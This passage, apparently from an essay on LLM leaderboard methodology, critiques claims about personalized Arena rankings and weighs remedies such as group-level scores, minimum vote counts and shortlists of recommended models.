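An older set of Arena data does identify voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* uses it to rank up to 20 models separately for each of the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. It reports that the average correlation between these personal rankings and the global ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. It concludes that a global leaderboard misleads most users.

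The first problem is that each person cast few votes. People sent 59 different prompts on average. Each vote compares two models, so with 20 models, each model gets about six comparisons per person (59 × 2 / 20). A model that truly wins half of its comparisons will often win two or four out of six. Chance alone gives its win rate a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

We can estimate how much this noise would lower the correlation if all 115 people had identical tastes. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of one person's win rates is 10² / (10² + 20.4²), or about 0.19. By the earlier formula for how noise shrinks a correlation, the average correlation with the global ranking would then be about √0.19, or 0.44. That is almost the same as the reported 0.43, even though it assumes no differences in taste. With a standard deviation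 of 15 points, the expected correlation would be 0.59, which would leave room for real differences in taste.

Those differences in rankings could still come from the prompts. One person in the study asked mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. Two people might agree about every answer and still rank the models differently because they asked about different topics.

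People's tastes can't explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04, because both figures come from the same votes by the same people. Each person's Elo ratings use only that person's votes, so Elo can't be smoothing personal rankings towards the global one, although *Personalized Benchmarking* suggests it does. The 0.43 shows that personal votes carry information about the shared ranking, and the Bradley–Terry fit seems to have lost it. With so few votes, that model can place an assistant that won its only comparison above one that won nine out of ten.

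Another result seems to support the idea that preferences differ from person to person. A neural network given each person's topics and writing style predicted their Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ratings did. But the test included only 18 people, and the researchers had chosen the network's design because it did well on those same 18.

#### What would settle it

The easiest check needs no new data. An evaluator can keep the pairs of models that each of the 115 people saw, replace their votes with random ones drawn from the global ranking's probabilities, and recalculate the correlations. If the new correlations also average 0.43 and 0.04, the original result is not evidence of personal taste.

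New data could answer the question directly. Each person would judge the same set of answers, and the evaluator would split each person's votes in half. If people have stable individual tastes, the two halves of one person's votes should agree better with each other than with other people's votes. This test would require far more votes per model than the 115 people cast. If true win rates vary by 10 points, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 100 comparisons per model. Each person would therefore need to cast 1,000 votes for 20 models, but only 150 for three.

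Having everyone judge the same answers removes differences in what people ask, but it also removes the aims behind their own problems. An evaluator studying how well assistants fit their users should therefore collect judgments of both the shared answers and answers to users' own questions. If two statisticians agree about the shared answers but disagree about which assistant serves their own work, the likely reason is that their tasks or aims differ.

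### Votes cast before anyone uses the answer

Leaderboard users vote after reading an answer, often before they can tell whether it served their purpose. The statistician whose warning disappeared might vote for the reply, and that vote would still count as a win even if the statistical model later proved unsuitable for the data.

Readers can see at once how long and well presented an answer is. On Showdown, Scale AI found that answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than their rivals, and only 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Long answers may often deserve to win, since they can contain more useful material. Scale AI adds length, formatting and loading time to its Bradley–Terry model to allow for these effects, which moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. But the adjustment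 can't separate length that helped the user from length that only made the answer look thorough.

Some votes come from prompts written with no real aim. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a popular test question about the number of r's in "strawberry", and more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting. Replies to a greeting often barely differ, yet voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, compared with 72.5% of all prompts.

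Regrouping the votes can't correct for answers that voters like at first but later regret. If lawyers prefer a well-presented contract clause that later fails, a ranking based only on lawyers' votes will still reward it. The evaluator has to ask some voters again after they have used the answer, and compare the two verdicts. Suppose 100 lawyers vote for model A's answer on reading it and 80 vote for model B's. A month later, 30 of those who chose A regret it, but only 10 of those who chose B do. Each model now has 70 satisfied voters, so A led only because the lawyers voted before using the answers.

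### The case for averages

Nearly everyone benefits from much of what makes a model good. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes to estimate why users gained from better models between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from more capable models, as measured by benchmark scores, reasoning and the amount of text a model can handle. For coding, the share was 71%. Users' tastes differed mostly over style, such as tone, length and formatting. If experts differ from other users only in these ways, an average score will rarely mislead them badly, and they can ask for a different style, such as a shorter answer.

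However, Caoui's data cover consumers writing in English, and they account for gains over time but don't show which users a given model serves badly. Capability was also only partly shared across tasks. Models with higher scores on coding benchmarks were worth more to users for coding and mathematics, but less for writing and casual conversation.

Averages also have a statistical advantage, because they draw on far more votes than any individual can cast. In the earlier case, where true win rates vary by 10 points, a ranking based on 59 of a person's own votes would correlate only about 0.44 with that person's true preferences. If the person's tastes correlated 0.6 with everyone else's, the global ranking would match their preferences better. A personal ranking becomes worth using only after many more votes, or if the person's needs are very unusual.

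An organisation may have to buy one assistant for everybody, which means weighing some people's losses against others' gains. The average score is a reasonable place to start if it measures how much value people get, and not just how many votes each assistant wins. The evaluator should also check whether the same assistant leads in every group large enough to measure. If it does, choosing by the average gives each of those groups the assistant that serves it best as a whole.

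### Comparing the remedies

#### Separate scores by group

Several leaderboards already divide their results. Arena offers filters for expert prompts and for prompts related to particular occupations, and its redesigned overview page has shown performance across categories since September 2026 (*Leaderboard Changelog*). Arena's filters and categories group conversations, while Scale AI can also group users because it verifies each user's profession, country, education, language and age.

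Neither approach would separate the two statisticians who ask the same question about convergence for different purposes, because they share a profession and a prompt category. A score for "statisticians" would average their votes just as a global score does. To separate them, an evaluator needs to group users by aim, using the sealed notes.

Jung and colleagues built an interface that shows which kinds of prompt make up the data and lets readers recalculate the ranking by giving some of them more weight. Ten people tried it, and their comments suggest that it helped them look beyond the global ranking. But a lawyer who gives full weight to legal prompts will still see a ranking based mostly on the opinions of people who aren't lawyers.

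#### Minimum group sizes

Small groups produce unreliable scores. On Showdown in September 2025, the leading model's score had a margin of error of about 8 points. If 3.7% of the votes came from lawyers, a score based on their votes alone would have a margin of error about five times as wide (1/√0.037), or more than 40 points. That is larger than the 38-point gap between first and third place.

Requiring a minimum number of votes can keep such scores from misleading readers, but the right minimum depends on the number of models. Moondra and colleagues required 50 votes. If all 50 compared the same two models, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 votes on that pair. Spread over the 1,326 possible pairs of 52 models, 50 votes provide very little information. The evaluator should also set a minimum number of people,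 because one lawyer could cast all 50 votes.

Requiring a minimum number of votes per group can also exclude the groups an evaluator most needs to see. If only 3.7% of voters are lawyers, getting 400 votes from lawyers on one pair takes about 10,800 votes in total. Recruiting lawyers directly would be much cheaper. The evaluator can then give their votes less weight in the overall average so it still reflects the whole population. If recruiting them isn't possible, the report should list lawyers as a group with too few votes, so readers don't assume the average applies to them.

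#### Several recommended models

The third option is to recommend a short list of models, such as A, B and F in the first population, that includes a good one for almost everyone. With this option, the evaluator doesn't have to define groups in advance, which helps when nobody knows which users are badly served.

Moondra and colleagues produced such lists from the Arena votes. The ten models on one list satisfied 52% of votes, compared with 35% for the global top ten. Most of these voters never saw most of the ten models, so the researchers estimated their reactions from the group rankings that best fitted each vote. The two totals don't seem to use the same scale, because Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on both lists but alone satisfies 16.2% of votes on one and 10.6% on the other. Whether the researchers' list is better than the global top ten still needs to be tested, ideally by giving people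 all of the recommended models to try.

A short list also leaves users to find the model that suits them. An expert who must test three assistants on real problems may lose more time than the best one saves, and may still choose wrongly after a few tries. Evaluators can reduce both risks by stating which users each model suits, which again requires scores by group. For the two statisticians, a useful recommendation would name one assistant for comparing conditions and another for studying individual differences, and state how many experts each choice is based on.
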